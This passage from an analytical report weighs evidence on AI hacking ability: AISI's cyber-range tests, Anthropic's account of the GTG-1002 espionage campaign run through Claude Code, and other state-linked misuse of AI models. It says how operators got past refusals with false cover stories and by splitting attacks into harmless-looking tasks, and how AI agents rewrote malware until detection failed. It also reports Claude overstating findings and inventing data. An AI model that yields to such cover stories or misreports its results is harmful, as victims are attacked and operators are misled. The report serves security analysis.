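Dean's method gives a reason to doubt this. He divided puzzle lengths by five to allow for the dead ends of real targets, and AISI had planted a route through The Last Ones, much as competition organisers do with their puzzles. If the range counts as a puzzle, the 4 hours become 48 minutes, almost exactly Dean's forecast for December 2025. His curve gives about an hour and three quarters for May 2026, which lies between 48 minutes and 4 hours. The result therefore fits a forecast that is roughly on schedule, but it doesn't establish whether the models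 were half a year ahead or half a year behind.

Other differences also loosen the match:

- Nobody was defending the network, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.
- Dean's horizon covers hacking tasks of every kind, and AISI repeated one attack ten times. Even for that one attack, 6 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.
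- Dean's standard is a top professional team, while AISI's 20 hours is an estimate for people who are skilled but not necessarily among the best. Faster hackers would make the task shorter and the model's horizon with it.
- Most of the 32 steps depend on the one before, so five people would struggle to share them out. If a real team needed more than 4 hours, the horizon would be longer.

AISI's results may also understate what the models can do, because AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens at that limit.

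### A network with defences

After the spring results, AISI built harder ranges. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months on the hardest, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that both models had solved it in every run they completed.

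| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
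| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Vishal Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. AISI designed it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its defences. It has separate office, administration and research zones, and its machines run software that automatically detects attacks. AISI did not deliberately leave a route through it. AISI told the models to gain control of the research zone and gave them no further guidance. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the systems and wrote or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on any earlier range.

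The strongest objection to The Last Ones doesn't apply to this result, since the models had to find a way in that nobody had planted. The result also resolves much of the doubt that Lifland and Kokotajlo had in February about how good AI systems are on their own. It is harder to place on Dean's scale, which measures how long people would need, because the models' running times can't be used to estimate that. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and took 42.6 hours and cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Unless a professional could do the same work in an hour or two, GPT-6.2 Astra easily meets Dean's condition that the AI cost no more than a human.

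AISI noted that it tested the models with their safeguards against hacking disabled, and that nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. It also turned off a standard Windows protection because it worked badly in the simulation. The network was small and ran entirely on its own servers, without the cloud services most companies use. A setup error let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they had no login details. AISI plans to correct this and test starting points both outside and inside the network.

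The error removed the first part of the attack, which AISI had meant the models to carry out. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that a model can take over a well-built network from within, but weak evidence that it can get into one.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also cautioned that it does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, though he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The magazine went further and described the Astra models as far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The test can't support that comparison, because AISI ran only OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, and Mythos Preview was tested months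 earlier on easier networks.

### Models that companies held back

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a limited group of partners who work on defence, under a programme called Project Glasswing (Airbus Protect, 2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* put the programme's cost at more than $100 million. The programme aimed to secure the world's most important software before others had models as capable.

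Anthropic was mainly concerned about the model's ability to find zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, and write code that exploits them. A flaw that an AI reports in real software is unconfirmed until someone else reproduces it or the maker fixes it. AISI confirmed that Mythos Preview could find and exploit weaknesses by itself, but in test systems that were vulnerable by design. In a later post, AISI added that defenders had reported significant advances in finding flaws with recent models. That supports Anthropic's general claim but doesn't show how many of the reported flaws were real and serious.

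Sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and OpenAI launched it without a catastrophe. The comparison is sound. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported AISI's finding that the two models were at a similar level, so withholding Mythos Preview did not keep the ability from others for long. But a few weeks without a catastrophe don't show that a model is harmless, since a public model can have safeguards and attackers need time to build a new tool into their operations.

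OpenAI later took a similar position in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, which named GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyber in its own safety framework. OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. It assigned the rating itself, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview nine months before OpenBrain starts keeping Agent-2 secret in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain hides what its model can do from nearly everyone, whereas Anthropic told the public about its model and shared it with other companies so they could fix their software. OpenBrain's safety team also worries about Agent-2 escaping, while Anthropic restricted its model because of what people might do with it.

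These tests also don't show that any real model is only slightly worse than the best human hackers, as Agent-2 is in the scenario. AISI rated tasks by how long experts need to complete them, and it did not test top hackers and models on the same network. The scenario also claims that Agent-2's danger comes from the number of copies, which looks more plausible by the end of 2026. At $168 a run, a thousand runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, well within the budget RAND assumes for a leading criminal group.

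The scenario is closer to the truth about where these skills come from. Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of training in coding and web browsing, and AISI likewise sees hacking ability increasingly emerging from general gains in autonomy and programming. Mythos Preview may be an exception, because Airbus Protect described its class of models as engineered specifically for security work, but the pattern also holds for GPT-5.5 and the Astra models, which are general-purpose.

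Alexander's prediction that AI hacking would alarm people before AI bioterrorism also did well, judged by which danger first led a company to withhold a model. Companies had taken precautions against biological misuse earlier, and Lifland and Kokotajlo noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their biological risk ratings by the time of their review. But both companies still released the models with the higher ratings to the public, while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of the hacking risk.

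### Whether defenders can keep up

*AI 2027* assumes that an AI far ahead of its rivals can break through their defences. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, disputed this on 10 July 2025 in *My response to AI 2027*, arguing that the leading AI's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He expected superhuman AI later than 2027 but didn't challenge the scenario's dates.

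On computer security, he argued that defenders have the long-run advantage. Software has a finite number of bugs, so a developer with a very good bug-finding AI can run it on every new version before release, leaving nothing for an attacker with the same AI to exploit. He conceded that an AI bug-finder available only to attackers would find many flaws in the short term. He also expected some bugs to survive, either because people's intentions are hard to specify or because companies prefer extra features to extra security in unimportant software. He thought neither reason applied to the systems that keep people alive. He added that if a hundred million superintelligent copies could not produce secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the scenario supposes.

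The weakest part of Buterin's essay is its evidence for the trend. He relied on a chart of falling bug rates that an AI research tool had compiled and that assumed top-quality security techniques. He acknowledged that he was more optimistic than most security experts. His argument also depends on good bug-finding tools being widely available, so a restricted release like that of Mythos Preview is a mixed case. It gives partners a head start on defense but leaves out everyone else.

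In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with his replies. He agreed that slower AI progress would leave more room to build defences, and that hostility to open models becomes riskier if Buterin is right. But he feared that if one company were six months ahead, a rival could not make up the gap even with trustworthy AI systems, because the stronger AI could think of an attack the rival had not prepared for or sabotage its preparations. Another commenter, Abram Demski, objected that the best AI systems in the scenario are allied with one another, so the defenders would be relying on tools made by their attackers. Both replies concern a hostile superintelligence in the late 2020s, so they can't be tested against the record up to 2026.

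The two sides disagree less about the end point than the exchange suggests. In his supplement, Dean tentatively expects both the US and China to approach a limit that favours defence through 2028. The dispute is about how dangerous the years before that are and whether defenders get through them.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, described a similar path in October 2025. He expected "a painful correction" followed by a far better situation, The Independent reported in *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. He worried that AI would reveal more flaws than organisations could sort through and repair. This is a gap in Buterin's argument, because he treats finding a bug as nearly the same as removing it. That may be true for a developer who checks code before release, but not for a hospital or power company running old software that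 is difficult to update.

In the year to the end of August 2026, the NCSC dealt with 337 incidents that needed its support, 80 of them nationally significant. According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on systems open to the internet, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and abuse of remote access services. Phishing and misuse of valid accounts don't require a software bug, so perfect code would have stopped only some of these attacks. The figures don't show how many attackers used AI.

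The NCSC's warnings became more urgent over the year. In November 2026 its chief executive, Richard Horne, told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years (The Straits Times, *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*). He said attackers could now find and exploit weaknesses that organisations had tolerated for too long, on a scale that had once been unimaginable, although AI had not invented new ways to attack. A month later, Zero Energy gave similar evidence from a network whose designers had tried to remove such weaknesses.

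Most of the evidence on defence so far consists of plans and early reports. The NCSC has proposed a "Cyber Shield", in which some AI agents look for weaknesses in a system and others defend it in real time. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the training company Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the findings. After Zero Energy, Haigh advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days. He acknowledged that none of his advice was new, which suggests that organisations are held back more by how slowly they apply such advice than by not knowing it.

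In September 2026, Buterin was still "quite optimistic about cybersecurity in the long term" and saw the transition as the main problem, according to Crowdfund Insider's report on one of his posts. AISI's tests since his essay suggest that attackers have the advantage during that transition. Within 2026, models went from taking over an undefended network in some attempts to taking over a hardened one every time. No one has yet published a comparable test in which AI systems also defend the network.

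## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In September 2025, more than a year before any model solved Zero Energy, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to attack real organisations. Claude Code lets Anthropic's AI model, Claude, write and run software on its own. Anthropic believes the hackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002.

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. The company's main account is a 13-page report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, added details under oath at a hearing of two US House subcommittees on 17 December 2025. The transcript is the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

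### Dates, targets and results

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, which according to Graham was within two weeks of the group's first confirmed attack. Over the next ten days the company worked out the campaign's extent, banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its report about seven weeks later, on 13 November.

The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful break-ins. A news summary, *Chinese cyberespionage campaign targeted roughly 30 companies, foreign governments, Anthropic says* (2025), put the number at up to four. Graham testified that most of the attempts failed. Anthropic has not named any victims, but it wrote that the group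 got into major technology companies and government agencies.

Some later accounts got the targets wrong. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the security training organisation SANS, Lee wrote that there were about 30 US targets. Graham had told the hearing that the targets were foreign governments and global companies. Some of those companies may be American.

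### Who did what in the six phases

The group built a framework around Claude Code that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to many copies of Claude. Anthropic describes the attacks in six phases.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Almost nothing | Chose the organisations and persuaded Claude to take part |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Surveyed the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
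| 3. Finding weaknesses | Found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested it | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Reviewed the logins and approved access to especially sensitive systems |
| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved the final choice of data to take |
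| 6. Keeping records | Wrote up the attack as it went along | Apparently passed their access to other teams |

Claude is trained to refuse to attack anyone. The operators got round this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. They also gave each copy of Claude only a small part of an attack, which looked harmless by itself. Graham added that the group spread the work over many accounts and disguised where its connections came from. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered one of Anthropic's detection systems.

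Anthropic gave timings for two example sequences. In one, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness, exploit it and start exploring the network from inside, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting what it found, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic did not say how typical these examples were.

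In the database example, Claude downloaded the results before the operator reviewed them, so the approval seems to have covered what the group would keep or pass on, not whether Claude could copy the data.

Anthropic's summary of its report estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The full report describes four, which were choosing the target, approving the break-in, approving the use of stolen logins and deciding what data to take. If each of the 30 targets counted as a campaign, operators would have made at most 180 critical decisions. The real number was probably much lower, because most attacks failed before the later approvals.

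It is hard to tell from these approvals how much Claude could have done alone. Graham listed them among the campaign's limitations, saying that the attack still needed a person at various points. But the group chose to build the approvals into its system, and spies have good reason to approve break-ins themselves, since a careless one can expose the whole operation.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

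Anthropic's report estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work independently. Anthropic based this on the pace of the operation, the number of requests to Claude and the patterns of activity. Anthropic did not publish a formula or say what counted as one unit of work.

The company has also described the figure in different ways. In the full report it is a share of "tactical" operations, which leaves out strategy. In the shorter summary it is a share of the whole campaign. Graham described it in his written testimony as the share of the campaign's tasks that Claude automated, and in his spoken testimony as the share of work that had previously required people. The last claim is the strongest, because a count of the tasks Claude performed would include some that no person would have done by hand. Reconnaissance relies heavily on scanning software that ran without supervision long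 before modern AI.

The figure also doesn't match the share of working time in the two examples, where the operator's minutes come to between 1% and 14% of the combined time. Anthropic put the human share of the effort at 10 to 20%. The difference may come from human work outside the examples, such as choosing targets and directing Claude.

The largest piece of human work is probably missing. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the framework, which people had to do before any attack could start. After that, an operator could enter a target and click a button. Building the framework would be a large share of the labour in a campaign against one target and a much smaller share in one against thirty, so the labour the group saved depends on how often it could reuse the framework.

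Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude. If the operators checked Claude's claims by hand or did some of the hacking themselves with other tools, Anthropic could not have counted that work, and Claude's real share would be lower than 80%. If they also used another company's AI, the total share done by AI could be higher.

Graham's second estimate, which he called preliminary, was that Claude let one operator do the work of a ten-person team. That would greatly reduce the labor needed, but the estimate measures the amount of work, not its quality. Much of a human team's value lies in knowing which results to trust, and in this campaign people still had to judge that.

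### Limits that Anthropic reported, and a correction

Claude claimed to have obtained logins that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks. In its full report, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently" overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, but its shorter summary mentions only occasional problems. Graham told Congress that the model frequently hallucinated, which supports the full report and suggests that the summary alone gives too favorable an impression of the AI.

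The group mostly used open-source tools of the kind that companies use to test their own security. Most of its custom work went into connecting those tools to Claude. Anthropic thought this made the campaign more worrying, because other groups could easily copy the approach. Because the group relied on existing tools, the campaign is weak evidence that AI could invent new ways to attack, and Graham confirmed that it produced none.

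Anthropic acknowledged that it can see only how people use Claude. It wrote that the case probably reflects how other leading models behave, but gave no evidence from those models. Its guess is reasonable for what other models can do, since several companies' models have similar abilities, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating how many attackers use them this way.

On 14 November, a day after publication, Anthropic corrected the summary's claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The corrected figure, which matches the full report, is thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original wording overstated the speed by a factor of hundreds or more.

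The correction weakens one of Anthropic's arguments. The company wrote that the pace proved Claude was working autonomously rather than answering questions typed by a person. Several requests per second is too fast for one person typing, but thirty copies of Claude each sending a request every ten seconds would produce three per second, and any programmer running many coding agents at once could reach that rate. The speed shows that software was sending the requests, which is consistent with Anthropic's account, but it isn't evidence of how good Claude's decisions were.

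### What the critics disputed

Security researchers objected most strongly to the absence of indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as an attacker's computer addresses or file fingerprints, that threat reports usually include so that other organisations can check whether the same group has attacked them. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a consultant who posts as Kostas T, who complained that Anthropic had given defenders none, and a specialist known as djnn, who pointed out that readers could verify very little of the report. Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne made the same point in the university's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, contrasting the report with a recent advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners that gave detailed indicators for other Chinese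 state-sponsored espionage. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to its article in the AI Incident Database.

Graham's testimony partly addresses this criticism. He said that Anthropic had notified the affected organisations, collected technical indicators and taken steps to share them with partners, including other leading AI companies with which it has agreements to exchange such information. This may have protected the people most at risk, but it does not help anyone else check the story. It also shows that the indicators the critics asked for existed and that Anthropic chose not to publish them. The company later changed its practice. Its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), included indicators, as Martin (2026) noted in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*,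 but it covers activity from December 2025 onwards and so does not cover GTG-1002.

The attribution to China had the same weakness at first. In November, Anthropic expressed high confidence in the attribution but did not explain why, as The Record's *Chinese state hackers used Anthropic AI systems in dozens of attacks* pointed out. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

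A month later, Graham gave three reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state. Anthropic had technical evidence from the network the group used to hide its access to Claude. The targets matched those the Chinese state was known to pursue. The operators also worked Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off.

The technical evidence could be the strongest of the three reasons, but outsiders cannot examine it. Many groups might be interested in the same targets. Anyone in the same time zone could keep the same office hours, and a careful group could fake them. The holidays are harder to explain, because China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October 2025. If the first confirmed attack came in September and Anthropic shut the campaign down that month, the evidence about holidays must come from other activity, perhaps earlier use of the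 accounts. Graham did not specify the holidays in his written testimony. Together, the three reasons make a Chinese group more likely than not, but they are weaker evidence of state sponsorship.

Graham also answered The Grugq's question. He argued that Chinese operators used an American model because it was the best available, and that US restrictions on chip exports had helped keep it ahead.

That argument also helps explain why critics suspected Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. When Senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, LeCun told him that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. The researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as "marketing guff".

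Anthropic used the case to ask for policies that it favours, and tighter limits on chips for China would hold back some of its competitors. But in his prepared testimony, Graham asked for government testing of AI models, better sharing of threat information and continued chip controls, not for restrictions on open-source models. LeCun also had an interest, since his employer published open models. The report is also poor advertising in some respects, because it describes customers tricking Claude into hacking companies and Claude getting its facts wrong. Vineeta Sangaraju, a researcher at the security company Black Duck, responded by asking why Anthropic's safeguards had worked so badly.

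Other critics doubted that the campaign was new or that Claude could have done so much. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes Dan Tentler, the founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could make AI models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time. That figure is the share of the work that Claude did, not how often it complied, but his underlying question is fair. Anthropic explained how the operators deceived Claude but did not publish how often it refused, so outsiders can't tell whether the deception was easy or took hundreds of attempts.

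Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, argued that the attackers were not inventing anything new, according to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Anthropic largely agrees about the techniques, but claims a first in how much of the operation an AI carried out. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, accepted that the methods may not have been new but considered the use of AI to coordinate them a critical development. The Stack also quoted a researcher at the security firm Huntress, known as Russian Panda, who found it interesting that attackers were using AI to automate "the boring stuff". That description is more modest than Anthropic's and fits the published facts well.

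### Whether anyone has confirmed it

Several institutions have repeated Anthropic's account, but they seem to have added no evidence to it.

On 26 November the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to request his testimony. The letter treats the campaign as established, but its footnotes cite only Anthropic's report and a Wall Street Journal article about it. The committee's members did not agree on how autonomous the campaign had been. Their press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), uses the phrase "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in its full title, which is a fair summary. At the hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen described attacks with little to no human interaction, which goes further than Anthropic did.

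MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, attributes the campaign to an espionage group with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. Its entry lists more than twenty techniques, all taken from Anthropic's report. In December 2026, the GTG-1002 entry in Malpedia, a threat library run by a German Fraunhofer institute, still linked to the same report, and the related articles were also Anthropic's. Both entries make the case easier to find, but neither independently confirms Anthropic's account.

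Royal Hansen of Google testified at the same House hearing that his company had found malware that queries AI models while it runs. This finding makes a campaign like GTG-1002 more plausible, but it is not evidence that this one happened.

Apparently no government agency or security firm had published its own evidence about the campaign by December 2026. The victims, the authorities that Anthropic contacted and the AI companies that received its indicators could most easily publish such evidence. Victims of espionage often keep quiet, so their silence is only weak evidence against Anthropic's account. Outside confirmation is possible in principle, since Microsoft had separately investigated the activity behind one of the later cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report.

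Someone very probably did use Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic is well placed to know what its customers asked Claude to do, and it had little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguards. Graham also repeated the account under oath. Anthropic has not published its method for the 80 to 90% figure or its evidence for the link to the Chinese state. It appears to have made both claims in good faith, but it could have got them wrong.

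### How it compares with the scenario

GTG-1002's campaign supports the prediction that Agent-1 would be a good hacker by late 2025 without special training in hacking. Claude Code is a general programming tool, and Anthropic traced the attack to Claude's general ability to follow complex instructions, write software, work for long stretches and use other programs. The group carried out the attack in September 2025 with a product anyone could buy, while in AI 2027 OpenBrain does not release Agent-1 until early 2026.

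The case also fits Lifland and Kokotajlo's different assessments of AI as a hacker's helper and AI as a hacker working alone. GTG-1002's operators supplied the framework, chose the targets and made the final decisions, and most of their attacks failed.

The campaign gives no reason to think that AI hackers were ahead of Dean's forecast. Graham's estimate of a ten-person team is far above the one top professional in Dean's table for December 2025, but the two figures measure different things. Graham counted all the work that Claude did, including work that led nowhere, while Dean's measure covers only tasks that the AI completes reliably.

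The scenario did not foresee how a foreign state would get this ability. Its Chinese spies target OpenBrain's secrets and weights, but none of them opens an account and uses OpenBrain's public model to break into other organisations. RAND's security levels cover neither this kind of misuse nor distillation. Graham told Congress that nobody had broken into Anthropic or compromised Claude's code. A company could reach SL5 for its weights and still sell access to a model with strong hacking skills to a hostile intelligence service that lied about its identity.

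Access as a customer is less useful than a stolen model because the company can monitor its customers and ban them, as Anthropic did within weeks. The campaign therefore gives Chinese intelligence a practical reason to want to steal a model, as it does in 2027 in the scenario, unless a freely available one becomes good enough first.

Washington also paid attention earlier than in AI 2027. The House hearing took place fourteen months before OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in the scenario, and it was prompted by a real campaign rather than a company's demonstration.

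## Other reports of state-linked hackers using AI models

AI companies caught other state-linked groups using their models both before and after GTG-1002. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published several threat reports since early 2025, and Microsoft tracks some of the same groups. In the earlier cases, hackers mostly used AI to write messages, look things up and fix code. Later cases included malware that queries a model while it runs and AI agents that carry out much of a break-in.

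### Help with writing, research and code

In January 2025 Google concluded that hackers used its Gemini models to work faster but gained no new abilities from them. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that the company banned accounts tied to two Chinese groups, APT5 and APT15. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the security industry's term for a skilled and usually state-backed group.) The users wanted help with scripts and server settings, and they gathered public information about US Special Operations Command and military networks. One of them was researching how to make a model run a security test by itself, reading the result of each command and choosing the next. By September, GTG-1002 was doing something similar with Claude Code.

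The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described Chinese-language accounts that overlapped with a group the security firm Volexity calls UTA0388. At least one of the accounts reportedly used an email address that had also sent phishing messages. The operators asked ChatGPT for polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers, in Chinese, English and Japanese, but left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated.

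Google's cases come from two editions of the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025 and February 2026.

| Group | Country alleged, and by whom | Model | Targets | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT5 and APT15 | China, by OpenAI | ChatGPT | US defence and government technology | Research and scripts; no break-in reported |
| UTA0388 | China, by OpenAI | ChatGPT | Taiwan's chip industry, US academics and think tanks, critics of the Chinese Communist Party | Phishing emails and help with malware; no break-in reported |
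| Korean-language accounts | North Korea suspected, but OpenAI made no attribution | ChatGPT | Activity overlaps with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions | No evidence that ChatGPT wrote the campaign's malware |
| MuddyWater | Iran, by Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini | Not named | The group exposed its own server, and Google disrupted the campaign |
| APT42 | Iran, by Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini | People it wanted to approach under a false identity | Not reported |
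| UNC2970 | North Korea, by Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini | Defence and security companies, through fake recruiters | Not reported |
| APT31 | China, by Google Threat Intelligence Group | Gemini | Specific US organisations | Plans for testing their defences; no break-in reported |

Several of these groups got past the models' refusals with cover stories, as GTG-1002 did with Claude. MuddyWater's operators pretended to be students finishing a university project. Another Chinese group, after Gemini refused to help with a compromised system, said it was playing in a hacking competition and got an answer. But hackers who use a company's model also give that company evidence. MuddyWater pasted in a script that contained the address of its control server and the encryption key, which helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt the campaign.

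OpenAI found no sign that its models had given any of these hackers abilities they could not have got from public sources. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it had not yet seen a state group "achieving breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". Both companies were judging what their models produced, and neither could measure how much time the models saved the hackers or how many more victims the hackers reached with their help. Writing a convincing phishing email in fluent Japanese requires no new ability, but phishing is still one of the most common ways into large organisations. These cases fit Lifland and Kokotajlo's view that AI was already a strong helper for human hackers at the end of 2025.

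### Remote workers under false names

Some North Koreans get into foreign companies by taking remote IT jobs under false identities. The US Justice Department had indicted fourteen of them over one such scheme before the AI companies reported on the practice. In June 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose behaviour matched these schemes, though it could not determine the users' locations or nationalities.

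The core operators used ChatGPT to tailor large numbers of résumés to job descriptions, with matching work histories and references. They also used it to draft messages recruiting people in the United States to take delivery of company laptops, so that someone abroad could work on them remotely. Other users, apparently contractors, had ChatGPT complete coding assignments and answer questions on applications and in live interviews. Some of these users seemed to be in Africa. OpenAI did not know how many of the applications led to a job.

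A worker with an invented identity could become the kind of compromised employee that Dean forecast inside OpenBrain, but only after being hired and gaining access to the most valuable information. OpenAI did not name any employer, so the case shows a route into technology companies in general but can't be used to estimate the risk to AI companies.

### Malware that consults a model while it runs

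In June 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group found the Russian group APT28 using a new kind of malware against Ukraine. The program posed as an image generator, requested commands from a language model and ran whatever came back, whereas most malware carries its instructions inside it. The commands collected details about the computer and copied documents, which the program then sent to the attackers. Google said it had not seen malware query a language model in a live operation before. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, also reported the program. Google did not say how many computers the program infected or what APT28 learned.

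The model was a version of Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba makes freely available. In its attack on Ukraine, the Russian group APT28 accessed the model through Hugging Face, an American company's online platform for sharing and running open models, probably with stolen credentials. Companies that make closed models could not have detected this by monitoring their own customers.

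The AI added little to the attack itself, because the program sent it fixed requests for ordinary commands that a programmer could have written into the program. Using AI probably helped the attackers by reducing the suspicious text that security software could find in the file.

Google listed four other programs with AI features that year and did not attribute any of them to a state. Two were experiments, including one designed to rewrite its own code with Gemini so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Its developers had switched off the rewriting function in the version Google first examined, and the program could not yet break into anything.

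### A Russia-linked group's automated campaign

A year later, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 and associates with Russia had made the rewriting idea work in real operations. The group's activity is the most extensive case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

When a security product began to recognise the group's malware, AI agents noticed, then changed and retested the code until nothing detected it. They then put the new version in place for the next attack. Attackers normally have to write a new tool each time defenders learn to recognise an old one. Anthropic argued that the extra work now falls on defenders, "at least in theory". It did not report how often rebuilt malware evaded detection on real targets, and defenders who look for suspicious behaviour instead of known code would be less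 affected.

The group also used AI to research targets, set up phishing sites, run commands on victims' systems and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person chose each target and stepped in mainly to improve the instructions the agents followed. Some jobs, such as renewing stolen access and copying files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule with nobody involved.

Most of the targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and many had to do with Ukraine's armed forces or with drones. The confirmed results include:

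- mail records from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute;
- the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts, and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system, which the group spent several days taking apart;
- more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, along with registry data on over half a million companies.

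In the hotel operation, the group broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, sent guests' connections through its own servers and tried to infect the guests' devices. It then combined what it stole from those devices with the hotels' guest records to find people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone manufacturers.

Anthropic counted more than 20 organisations that the group targeted in its planning, reconnaissance and live operations. CyberScoop reported in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) that the campaign "hit" more than 20, although Anthropic had counted targets rather than victims. Anthropic's report also said that the group scanned the email and remote access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government bodies alone, which is hard to reconcile with its total. The total may leave out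 organisations that the group only scanned.

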